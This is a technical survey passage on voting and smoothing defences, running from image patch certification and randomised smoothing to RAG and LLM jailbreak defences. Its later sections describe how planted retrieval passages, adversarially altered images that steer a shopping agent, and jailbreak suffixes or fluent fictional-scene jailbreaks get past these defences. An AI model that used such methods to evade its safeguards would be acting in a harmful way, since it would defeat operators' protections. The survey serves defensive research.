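In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) drop PatchCleanser's second round of masking to save computation. They place the masks so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

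However, CertMask's rule as described seems to have a gap. Suppose a patch fools all the members that can see it except one. The correct label then appears k + 1 times, no label appears exactly k times, and the most common label, which is wrong, wins. PatchCleanser uses a second round to deal with such cases. CertMask's certified figures may be too high unless its proof rules these cases out in some other way.

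Other successors change what the defence certifies. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers classifiers that assign several labels to one image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies only that the correct label stays among the top few. With a patch covering 2% of the image, it certified that the label stays in the top five for 66.4% of images, 4.2 percentage points more than PatchGuard.

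### Separate answers for each retrieved passage

Some inputs already come in parts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages found by a search tool, and an attacker may have planted one of them. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers once per passage, or per small group of passages, and the defence combines the answers.

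RobustRAG answers multiple-choice questions by vote, and the lead it needs to be safe is smaller than 2k. Suppose the system uses the top ten search results and an attacker gets one malicious page among them. That page pushes out the tenth result, but the other nine still produce the same answers. The attacker can only add a vote, so a lead of more than one among those nine is enough. With k planted passages, the lead among the remaining passages must exceed k. If the attacker can instead rewrite passages that had supported the winner, the original lead must exceed 2k.

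Free text is harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two methods for this:

- The keyword method extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each one at most once per answer, and keeps the common ones. The model then answers the question from those keywords alone, without seeing any passage.
- The decoding method builds one answer word by word. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word after reading each passage separately. If the lead is too small, it uses the word the model would choose with no passages at all.

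With Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, the keyword method answered 71% of short questions correctly without an attack and was certified to answer 38% correctly with one malicious passage out of ten. Reading all ten passages together gave 69% accuracy without an attack and no guarantee under attack. On multiple-choice questions, the vote had 81% clean accuracy and 71% certified accuracy. Each test used only 100 questions, so these figures are uncertain by up to ten points. When malicious passages contained hidden instructions, the ordinary system's accuracy on the short questions fell to 5%, while the keyword method's was 72%.

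Several successors look for an uncorrupted majority among the passages themselves. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses a geometric median to estimate the direction on which most passages agree, and gives the model only the passages identified as trustworthy. *PRA-RAG* (2026) represents combinations of passages as points in space and picks a centre that covers most of them. In one test with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG had 62% accuracy under attack, and the attacker's chosen answer appeared only 1% of the time.

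*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the defence to the search step. Xiang and colleagues had suggested this to reduce the number of bad passages before any vote. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) also cites ReliabilityRAG, a provable defence for web search whose team includes three of RobustRAG's authors.

### How much accuracy does splitting cost?

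The table compares accuracy on unattacked inputs with and without a defence that splits or masks the input. The last column gives certified accuracy against a patch covering about 2% of the picture, or against one malicious passage out of ten.

| Task and defence | Whole input (%) | With the defence (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, band voting | 97.0 | 83.8 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet, band voting | 76.1 | 44.4 | 14.0 |
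| ImageNet, PatchGuard | 76.1 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Imagenette, PatchGuard | 99.6 | 95.0 | 86.7 |
| Traffic signs, PatchCleanser with masked training | 99.2 | 93.7 | 60.0 |
| Short questions, RobustRAG with keywords | 69 | 71 | 38 |

Splitting the input lowers accuracy only slightly when almost any part of it is enough to classify the whole. A 17×17-pixel square is often enough to distinguish Imagenette's ten very different classes, but it is much less useful for ImageNet's thousand. Nearly all the accuracy PatchGuard loses on ImageNet comes from using a network that sees only small regions. That network scores 56.5% before any masking, about 20 points below ResNet-50, and masking lowers accuracy by only another two points.

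One web page often answers a short factual question, but writing a biography requires several. An automatic judge gave the ordinary system's biographies 78.4 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for the decoding method and 64.8 for the keyword method. Xiang and colleagues didn't test questions that require combining facts from different passages, which a member that sees only one passage can't answer. Larger groups of passages help, but they leave fewer members to vote. With three passages per group, the decoding method recovered the seven points it had lost on short questions but lost some certified accuracy.

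Band voting is also slow, because the network runs once per band. Xiang and colleagues measured 388 milliseconds per image, against 12 for ResNet-50 and 17 for PatchGuard with the small-region network. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), a later version built on vision transformers reduced the computation without a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

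### When some members are themselves hostile

An attack also reaches only a few members when the members are separate models with different owners and only some of the owners are dishonest. Dhasade and colleagues tested this case with 17 models, four of them hostile. A vote is then safe if the winner leads by more than eight votes, for example 13 to 4. Their theorem protects a trimmed mean only when the margin in the honest members' average is large enough relative to their disagreement, and the standard rules for combining predictions did badly in their tests.

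Their alternative is a trained rule with the form

output = h((1/N) Σᵢ g(p(i)))

where p(i) is member i's list of probabilities and g and h are small neural networks. The sum ignores the order of the members, so training has to consider only which members are hostile. There are 2,380 ways to choose four out of 17, and a small random sample of them is enough. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick up to four members at random and replace their outputs with random probabilities.
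2. Adjust those probabilities, using gradients, to make the rule's error as large as possible.
3. Repeat this for several random choices of members, and keep the largest error found.
4. Update g and h to reduce that error.

When the rule is in use, a trimmed mean replaces the plain average inside it.

On CIFAR-100, the network had a worst-case accuracy of 47.4% with neither protection, 65.1% with adversarial training alone, 67.0% with the trimmed mean alone and 68.0% with both. The trimmed mean alone, which adds no computation to training, therefore achieved almost all of the combined gain. Using both added about five points on CIFAR-10 and about one on news articles. Adversarial training is easier here than on images because a hostile member can only submit a valid list of probabilities. Accuracy did not fall when the attacker took more steps than were used in training. Dhasade and colleagues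 report an improvement of 4.7 to 22.2 points over the best standard rule, but their rule, unlike the standard ones, needs labelled training data.

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study which rule for combining experts' answers to a yes-or-no question is best in the worst case. They assume that the hostile experts know the truth and everyone else's answers, and that the honest experts may all make the same mistakes. If the penalty is the distance between the rule's output and the truth, and the hostile share is not too large, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest answers, where k is the number of hostile experts, and averages the rest.

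Guo and Kong's formula gives the worst-case excess error when some experts are hostile. If honest experts are wrong 15% of the time on a question where yes and no are equally likely, this error is 0.15 with no hostile experts, 0.20 when a fifth of the group is hostile and 0.45 when two fifths are. It depends on the hostile share, not the number of experts, because the honest experts may all be wrong together.

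Guo and Kong also trained 100 image classifiers on random parts of CIFAR-10, used them to predict whether a picture belonged to a chosen class, and added hostile members that always contradicted the honest majority. Averaging did well with few hostile members and badly with many, while a majority vote stayed close to the best rule throughout. The vote is stable because each added member can reduce the correct answer's lead by only one, and that lead is 80 if 90 of the 100 honest models are right.

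The result is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems, because Guo and Kong averaged yes-or-no answers and scored the average as a probability. If 90 members are right and ten are wrong, the average gives the correct answer 90%, and adding 40 hostile members reduces that to 64%. The penalty grows, but the correct answer still has more than half, so the average and the vote would give the same label.

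## When can a combined prediction be proved stable?

Band voting loses its guarantee when a perturbation reaches every member. Randomised smoothing takes the most common label over many noisy copies of an input, and its guarantee holds even when the perturbation reaches every copy, as long as the perturbation's length stays within a limit.

### How noise turns a vote into a guarantee

The version most researchers use comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f be any classifier, and let the defence add independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over all possible noise:

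g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every image within a straight-line distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

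The guarantee holds for a shared perturbation because adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ and leaves its shape unchanged. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a classifier that is right on nearly all of the old cloud can't be wrong on most of the new one. In the worst case, all of f's errors lie on the side towards which the attacker pushes. The share of copies with the correct label then falls to

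Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and no classifier with the same p_A can do worse. Take σ = 0.25 and an image that f labels correctly on 99% of noisy copies. A perturbation of length 0.25 can't push that share below 91%, and one of length 0.5 can't push it below 63%. At a length of 0.58 the worst case reaches one half, and the guarantee ends. The formula therefore puts a ceiling on p, the error rate per draw that decides whether a large vote fails. Attacks can only show that p is at least a certain size.

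Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because the classifier might be the worst case consistent with those two values. It usually isn't, so the true safe radius is often larger.

The theorem allows f to be random, but f may take only the noisy copy as input. DiffPure qualifies because it adds Gaussian noise once and then works only from the result. On CIFAR-10, its noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17. GDMP doesn't qualify in the same way, because its guidance uses the attacked image at every denoising step.

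### How many draws does a guarantee take?

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify n fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p_A that is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

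The lower bound on p_A is highest when all n copies agree. It is then 0.001^(1/n), because if p_A were any smaller, all n copies would agree less than 0.1% of the time. The table gives the resulting radii for σ = 0.25. Its last column converts each radius into the largest change the guarantee covers when all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount.

| Draws, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius | Equal change covered |
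|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0007 | 0.003/255 |
| 128 | 0.947 | 0.41 | 1.9/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 2.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |

Nine draws can't certify anything at this error rate, even if they all agree. A change of 8/255 to every number has a length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, so none of these votes can certify stability against it, including votes of 10 to 128 draws, the sizes used in the purification tests.

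Adding draws doesn't solve the problem. Certifying a radius of 1.0, which is 4σ, takes about 218,000 agreeing draws, and certifying a radius of 1.74 takes about four trillion. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) measured a speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second for a denoiser and classifier on one A100 processor. At that speed, certifying one picture at a radius of 1.74 would take about 150 years.

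Adding more noise lowers the p_A needed for a radius of 1.74 to about 0.96 at σ = 1, but few images are still recognisable under that much noise. In the tests of *CEAR*, the ensemble defence that uses the geometric median described earlier, the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 on CIFAR-10 was 10%. Certification is difficult partly because a ball of radius 1.74 contains every 8/255 change but also much larger changes to a few pixels, and the guarantee has to cover those too.

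Certifying a prediction is also different from making one. The guarantee applies to g, which is defined by an infinitely large vote, whereas a working service takes a small vote. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but only 0.15 seconds to label it with 100 draws. Their labelling procedure abstains if the winning label's lead is too small to trust. At one noise level, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

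An attacker can exploit this while staying within the certified radius, by pushing the correct label's share down to just over one half. The service then abstains most of the time, and a majority vote over a few draws, with no option to abstain, would be wrong nearly half the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct label keeps a lead. For example, guaranteeing it a 60% share reduces the radius by σΦ⁻¹(0.6), from 0.95 to 0.89 in the last row of the table. Anywhere within that smaller radius, a majority vote over 101 draws would be wrong at most about 2% of the time.

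### Does the guarantee extend to averages and medians?

The guarantee for a vote also applies to the average of any output between 0 and 1. If q is a class's average probability over all noisy copies, a perturbation δ can't reduce that average below Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ). A vote is the special case in which each copy contributes 0 or 1.

Either voting or averaging can certify the larger radius, depending on the classifier's probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.25, and the classifier assigns dog a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy. The vote is unanimous and, with 100,000 draws, certifies a radius of 0.95, while the average of 0.6 certifies only 0.06. If the classifier instead assigns dog 0.99 on 55% of copies and 0.4 on the rest, the vote share of 0.55 certifies a radius of 0.03, while the average of 0.72 certifies 0.15.

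Averaging logits gives a guarantee only if the logits have known limits, and the guarantee is weak if those limits are wide. Suppose the margin can be anywhere from −20 to 20 and is exactly 5 on every draw. The bound for averages first rescales this to (5 + 20)/40 = 0.625 and certifies a radius of only 0.08. Because the bound uses only the average, it must also hold when 62.5% of draws have a margin of 20 and the rest have −20.

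Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, avoid this with median smoothing, which returns the median of f's outputs over the noise. For any perturbation shorter than r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original outputs:

Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

At r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If every draw has a margin of 5, both percentiles are 5, and only the number of draws limits the radius. The proof applies the theorem for votes to the yes-or-no question of whether an output falls below a given threshold, so the outputs don't need to be bounded.

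For a choice between two labels, median smoothing adds nothing to a majority vote. The median margin is certain to stay positive if the fraction of original draws with a negative margin is below Φ(−r/σ), which is the same condition that certifies the vote. The median is useful when the output is a number, such as the position of the box an object detector draws around a car. If half the draws put the box in one place and half in another, the median is a position the detector produced, whereas the mean falls between the two.

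Chiang and colleagues tested this on a standard detector, with 2,000 noisy copies per image, σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36. Even without an attack, the method lowered average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes, from 48.66% to 32.04%. The certified score was 4.18%. Their attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, and they concluded that the guarantee is probably very loose. But the attack took 20 steps with five draws each, far fewer than the attacks that later broke purifiers used, so the result is weak evidence of what the detector can withstand.

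A denoiser in front of the detector made the largest difference. Without it, the clean score was 9.49% and the certified score 0.44%.

### Denoising before the vote

Denoising fits the proof because the theorem assumes nothing about f. A defender can let f be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, and any improvement in the denoiser raises p_A and so the radius. Carlini and colleagues built such a defence entirely from existing models. They add Gaussian noise, find the point in a diffusion model's schedule with the same noise level, remove the noise in one pass and classify the result. The matching point satisfies

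σ² = (1 − α)/α

where α is the quantity in DiffPure's noising formula and σ is measured on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1.

On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had certified 49% with a network trained on noisy images. Only part of the gain came from using a stronger classifier with more training data. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7%, compared with 43% for the 2019 method.

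Carlini and colleagues found that one denoising pass worked better than the full random process. Each random step adds new noise, which destroys information about the picture, and the model then fills in plausible details that can belong to another class. A deterministic process with 18 steps did better than a single pass, raising one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at the highest noise level.

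*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random process and adds a second vote inside each noisy draw. It denoises every noisy copy 40 times with different random seeds, classifies the 40 results and records only the most common label. That label counts as one draw in the outer vote, which supplies the guarantee. The proof still holds because it allows f to be random.

An inner vote can increase the radius when noisy copies usually get the correct label. Suppose every noisy copy has a 70% chance of a correct label each time the defence denoises it. Without an inner vote, p_A is 0.70, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.13. An inner vote over 40 denoising runs is right more than 99% of the time, which raises the radius to about 0.6. On noisy copies that usually get a wrong label, the inner vote makes a correct label less likely. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this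 account: more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered it without one, probably because the extra steps add randomness.

Repeating a multi-step reconstruction takes much more computation. With ten denoising steps and 40 repetitions, each noisy copy requires 400 passes through the diffusion model. Certifying an ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies, the number Carlini and colleagues used, would require four million passes, compared with 10,000 at one pass per copy.

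More recent work has improved the classifier without changing the certificate. A single denoising pass estimates the noise inaccurately, so it produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use gradients to find the noise patterns whose denoised images mislead the classifier most, and train it on those images.

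The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using each method's best noise level for each radius. The CIFAR-10 figures for Carlini and colleagues come from a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images.

| Images and radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
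| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0 | 35.5 | 37.4 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49.0 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 74 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 67.0 | 64 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 40 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 25.8 | 29 |

No method has the best results in every setting. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art, but their comparison leaves out DensePure, which has higher figures on ImageNet at three of the four radii shown. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their ImageNet figures is uncertain by roughly nine points, and the order of the last two columns is uncertain too. However, their method takes much less compute to run and used a classifier less than a third the size of DensePure's. Its lead on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 is clearer, since the gap is nine points and was measured on 500 images.

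All four methods use one noise level for every image, which forces a compromise between small and large radii. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the method with σ = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1, it certified 29.5% at a radius of 2.0, but only 50.0% at 0.5.

Choosing the noise separately for each image is risky, because a perturbation might change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by also certifying the choice. A first smoothed classifier picks the noise level, and a second uses that level to label the image. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and the permitted error rate is split between them. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise.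 Labelling an image takes about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for sampling by treating the network as linear close to the input and calculating how the noise spreads through it. The paper reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Because real networks aren't linear, such a guarantee also depends on how well the approximation holds, whereas Cohen and colleagues' counting method doesn't have this condition.

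### Does a robust rule inside each draw help?

*CEAR* uses the same two-level structure as DensePure, but its inner members are different networks. Five networks classify each noisy copy, a rule combines their probabilities into one label, and an outer vote over the noisy copies gives the final answer. The rule is either the geometric median or an average weighted by each network's certified accuracy on validation images.

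The proof substitutes the whole ensemble for f in the proof by Cohen and colleagues. It is valid, but the guarantee applies to the outer vote, whereas the paper's corollary describes the ensemble itself as robust. The proof does not use the geometric median's high breakdown point. Averaging the logits would give the same formula, so an inner rule helps only if it makes the ensemble's label more consistent under noise.

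*CEAR* recommends the geometric median at small radii and weighting at larger ones. But the results it highlights for the two rules also come from different training methods. One method trains all five networks on images with the same noise level, while the other varies the level by up to half in either direction. Comparing the rules within each method leads to a different conclusion. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, in percent.

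| Training noise and radius | Geometric median | Weighted average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level, 0.5 | 44 | 42 | 38 |
| Same level, 1.0 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Same level, 1.5 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Varied level, 0.5 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| Varied level, 1.0 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| Varied level, 1.5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

On CIFAR-10, the better of the paper's two rules depends on the training method. The geometric median matches or beats weighting at every radius and σ tested when training uses the same noise level, but weighting matches or beats the geometric median in every case when training uses varied noise.

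The MNIST results fit the paper's explanation better. At σ = 1 with the same training noise, the geometric median does best at radii up to 0.75, and weighting does best from 1.0. On TinyImageNet, at σ = 0.125 with the same training noise, a plain majority vote is best or tied for best at every radius with a non-zero result.

Gaps of one or two points may not be meaningful, because *CEAR* doesn't state how many draws or what error rate it used. Two entries also look wrong. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, yet a single-network baseline on TinyImageNet goes from 7% at 0.4 to 9% at 0.5. At a radius of 4σ, the results are zero for every method, dataset and noise level except for 5% for weighting on CIFAR-10. The zeros suggest that there were too few draws to certify that far, in which case the 5% shouldn't be possible either.

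The weights probably matter less than the rule's name suggests. If the five networks' certified accuracies were spread evenly from 30% to 40%, their weights would range only from 0.17 to 0.23, and the result would be close to an unweighted mean of their probabilities. The comparison doesn't include an unweighted mean, so it can't show whether weighting helps.

It is also unclear which rule produced the geometric-median results. *CEAR* gives the standard definition, but its discussion of how much computation the rule needs describes averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which always picks the same class as the logit mean. If the code follows the second description, the experiments compared two kinds of average and a vote, but no median.

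## Do these rules work for language models and agents?

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its outputs are easy to count or average. A language model writes text, and an agent built on one takes actions, such as choosing a product on a web page. The same rules work for an agent whose output is as short as a product number. For longer text, the defender first has to decide which answers count as the same.

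### Purifying what an agent sees

Lin and colleagues put purifiers in front of an agent that runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. Their test procedure, AgenticPure, has the agent answer questions about the writing in a photograph and, in a separate task, pick the product the user requested from a shop page showing five. The main purifier, DC-4, works on overlapping tiles, which keeps the image at full resolution. It adds more noise to the areas the model attends to most, then removes the noise in four steps.

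AgenticPure scores k draws of the same input in three ways. *Vote-k* takes the majority vote, *logit-k* averages the logits, and *mean-k* scores each draw separately and averages the scores.

Mean-k averages the accuracy of k separate predictions and never combines them into a single answer for the agent to act on. Its expected value is the accuracy of one draw, and extra draws only make the measurement less noisy. If 14 of 20 purified copies of a photograph lead to the right answer, mean-20 scores that photograph 70%, while vote-20 scores it 100%.

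This explains the two figures given at the start for unattacked photographs, where DC-4 lost 10.8 points with mean-4 and 4.0 with vote-20. The difference shows that an answer based on 20 draws is better than an answer based on one. It doesn't show that voting beats averaging, because mean-4 doesn't average predictions. Lin and colleagues chose the vote using the same 250 questions that produced the 4.0-point loss, so that loss may be slightly understated. On 1,000 new questions, the loss was 5.9 points.

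Voting couldn't repair damage that all the reconstructions shared. Many purifiers first resize the image to 256 × 256 pixels, which destroys small text. When Lin and colleagues did this, accuracy fell by 35.7 points even with a vote over eight reconstructions.

On the shop pages, the agent's answer is one digit, so each draw gives five logits that are simple to average. DC-4 was most accurate on unattacked pages with Logit-4, which lost 3.0 points. For two other purifiers, a vote over eight or ten draws worked best.

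### When the attacker knows about the purifier

The attacker in the shop test alters the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent pick it. Lin and colleagues first used attackers who knew the agent's model but not the purifier, then optimised new attacks through each purifier, on the exact page the agent would see. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent over 60 pages, with 95% intervals.

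| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5 (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5 (45.0 to 70.0) |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the main area | 89.2 (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8 (70.8 to 90.0) |
| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 85.0 (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8 (38.3 to 63.3) |
| JPEG compression | 40.0 (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3 (1.7 to 16.7) |

DC-4 lost 30 points once the attacker knew about it. The attacker controls only one of five photographs, but each draw purifies the whole page, so the altered photograph enters all four draws. Purification also left much of the attack in place. For smooth perturbations, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained after DC-4.

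Lin and colleagues chose the rules on clean inputs and didn't compare them under attack, so a vote over the same draws might do better or worse than 57.5%. The noise level clearly mattered, since raising it outside the main area kept accuracy at 80.8% against an informed attacker, though it increased the loss on unattacked pages from 3.0 to 5.3 points.

All the purifiers' figures in the last column are upper limits, because the attack, though it had exact gradients, ran for only 60 steps and averaged two draws at each step. Tripling the number of steps on 20 pages lowered DC-4's accuracy by only 2.5 points. This is weak evidence that 60 steps were enough, because accuracy in this check started at 97.5%, far above the 57.5% for all 60 pages. In another check, on ten pages, DC-4 scored higher at a budget of 24/255 (75%) than at 8/255 (70%). That could be a sign of gradient masking, but a five-point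 gap on ten pages means little.

### Voting over altered prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some automated jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking characters to the request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile, and that changing a tenth of their characters at random could stop nearly all such attacks. Their defence uses this fragility as follows:

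1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which may be a list of key phrases or another model, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. The defence takes a majority vote over these decisions and returns a random answer from the winning side.

The judge reduces each free-text answer to yes or no so that the votes can be counted. The vote therefore protects only the yes-or-no result. The text the user receives comes from a single draw, and the other answers don't correct mistakes in it.

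SmoothLLM needs far fewer copies than image defences do, partly because a tied vote counts as a failed attack. With two copies of a prompt, both must jailbreak the model for the attack to succeed. Robey and colleagues found that using two copies, altered by swapping characters, reduced one attack's success rate on the model Vicuna from 98.0% to 13.9%.

Random character changes also damage ordinary prompts. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that Vicuna scored 46.8% on instruction following without a defence, but only 19% to 29% with SmoothLLM. Their own defence instead has the model rewrite the prompt in one of seven ways, such as paraphrasing, summarising or translating it, and a small trained network chooses which to use for each prompt. Vicuna scored 44.2% with this defence.

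In semantic smoothing, the judge instead checks whether the model refused. This separates refusals from harmless answers, such as a soup recipe, which a judge that looks for harmful answers would label the same way. A defence can then use the vote only to decide whether to answer the user's original prompt, as *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does. Its method is also the closest text equivalent of purification, because it damages each copy of the prompt at random and then repairs it by rewriting.

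Robey and colleagues describe a variant of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As described, this would undo the defence, because an attack that failed on every altered copy would pass the vote, and the model would then answer the original prompt with the attack intact. But they report about the same robustness as before, so their code may work differently from the description.

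The same judge labels every answer, so its mistakes can affect all the copies. When SmoothLLM changed too many characters, models often replied that the question made no sense, and several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results for SmoothLLM with Llama Guard, a separate safety model, as the judge than with a search for key phrases.

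A service with a perfect judge of harmful answers could withhold those answers and wouldn't need a vote. Ji and colleagues tested a similar defense, in which the model screens its own answers. Across three kinds of attack on Vicuna, this filter let through 4% to 30% of attacks, compared with 2% to 26% for semantic smoothing. But the filter also blocked harmless answers, which reduced the instruction-following score to 28.7%. Semantic smoothing's main advantage in this comparison was that it interfered less with ordinary use.

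### What the guarantees assume

SmoothLLM's guarantee uses the same vote formula as a two-class image classifier. Each altered copy is safe with probability α, and the defence succeeds if at least half of the copies are safe. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails if at least k of its characters change and always works otherwise. α is then the probability that at least k of the changed characters are in the attacker's string. For example, if 100 of a prompt's 240 characters are the attacker's, 24 characters are changed at random, and k is 6, about 98% of copies are safe.

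Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once k or more characters change, and found that it rarely holds for two small models. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, and the curves they fitted levelled off above zero. They therefore allow a probability ε that an attack survives k or more changes. If ε is 5%, at least 93% of copies in the same example are safe, and the formula gives the defence a success rate above 99% with only two copies.

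That figure is probably too optimistic, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε as an average over many attacks, but the formula needs a value that holds for each one. Suppose 5% of attacks survive every change and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but adding copies can't bring the attacker's success rate below 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

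Lin, Niu and colleagues offer a theorem that covers any defence of this type. To refuse an attack with probability 1 − ε, where ε is now the vote's own failure rate, it is enough that the model refuses each copy with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the theorem requires the model to refuse each copy at least 89% of the time. The paper calls this bound tight, but summing the vote formula directly gives only about 70%. More importantly, the theorem doesn't limit how far an attacker can lower the refusal rate. Randomised smoothing provides such a limit for images, so its guarantee is much stronger.

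Semantic smoothing has no formal guarantee, and it would be hard to give it one. The proof for images depends on knowing how much the distributions of noisy copies of the original and attacked images overlap. No comparable formula exists for paraphrases, and the model that writes them also reads the attacker's text and may be influenced by it.

### What later tests found

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a smooth approximation of SmoothLLM and found that it was no stronger than an ordinary attack. That may only mean that the adaptive attack was weak, as in the first tests of CrossMax. Ji and colleagues aimed two automated attacks directly at semantic smoothing. These succeeded against the defended Vicuna 34% and 42% of the time, compared with 20% and 26% when the attacks were designed for the undefended model.

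Tests from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable to language-model defences in general. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attackers, including people, to break 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. It argues that researchers no longer test most such defences against strong adaptive attacks, although work on images showed years ago that these tests are needed. Lin, Niu and colleagues ran one adaptive attack on both SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing. Both defences blocked some attempts, but on most models they let slightly more through than in the ordinary test, and SmoothLLM let more through than semantic smoothing. Lin, Niu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a single attack, so stronger attacks may well do better.

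Even attackers who know nothing about the defence can get past these votes by writing fluent prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested existing public jailbreaks on six models. On average, slightly more attacks succeeded with SmoothLLM or semantic smoothing than with no defence. Four of the models refused every prompt even with no defence, so the result depends mostly on the other two. The increases are too small and uneven to show that voting makes models less safe, but the results show no consistent protection.

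Pratap and colleagues attribute the failures to the form of the attacks. A fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, for example by setting up a fictional scene, and changing a few letters leaves that meaning intact. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it preserves the attack too. All the copies then still carry the attack, just as purified images can all keep a smooth change in colour, and a majority of them may jailbreak the model.

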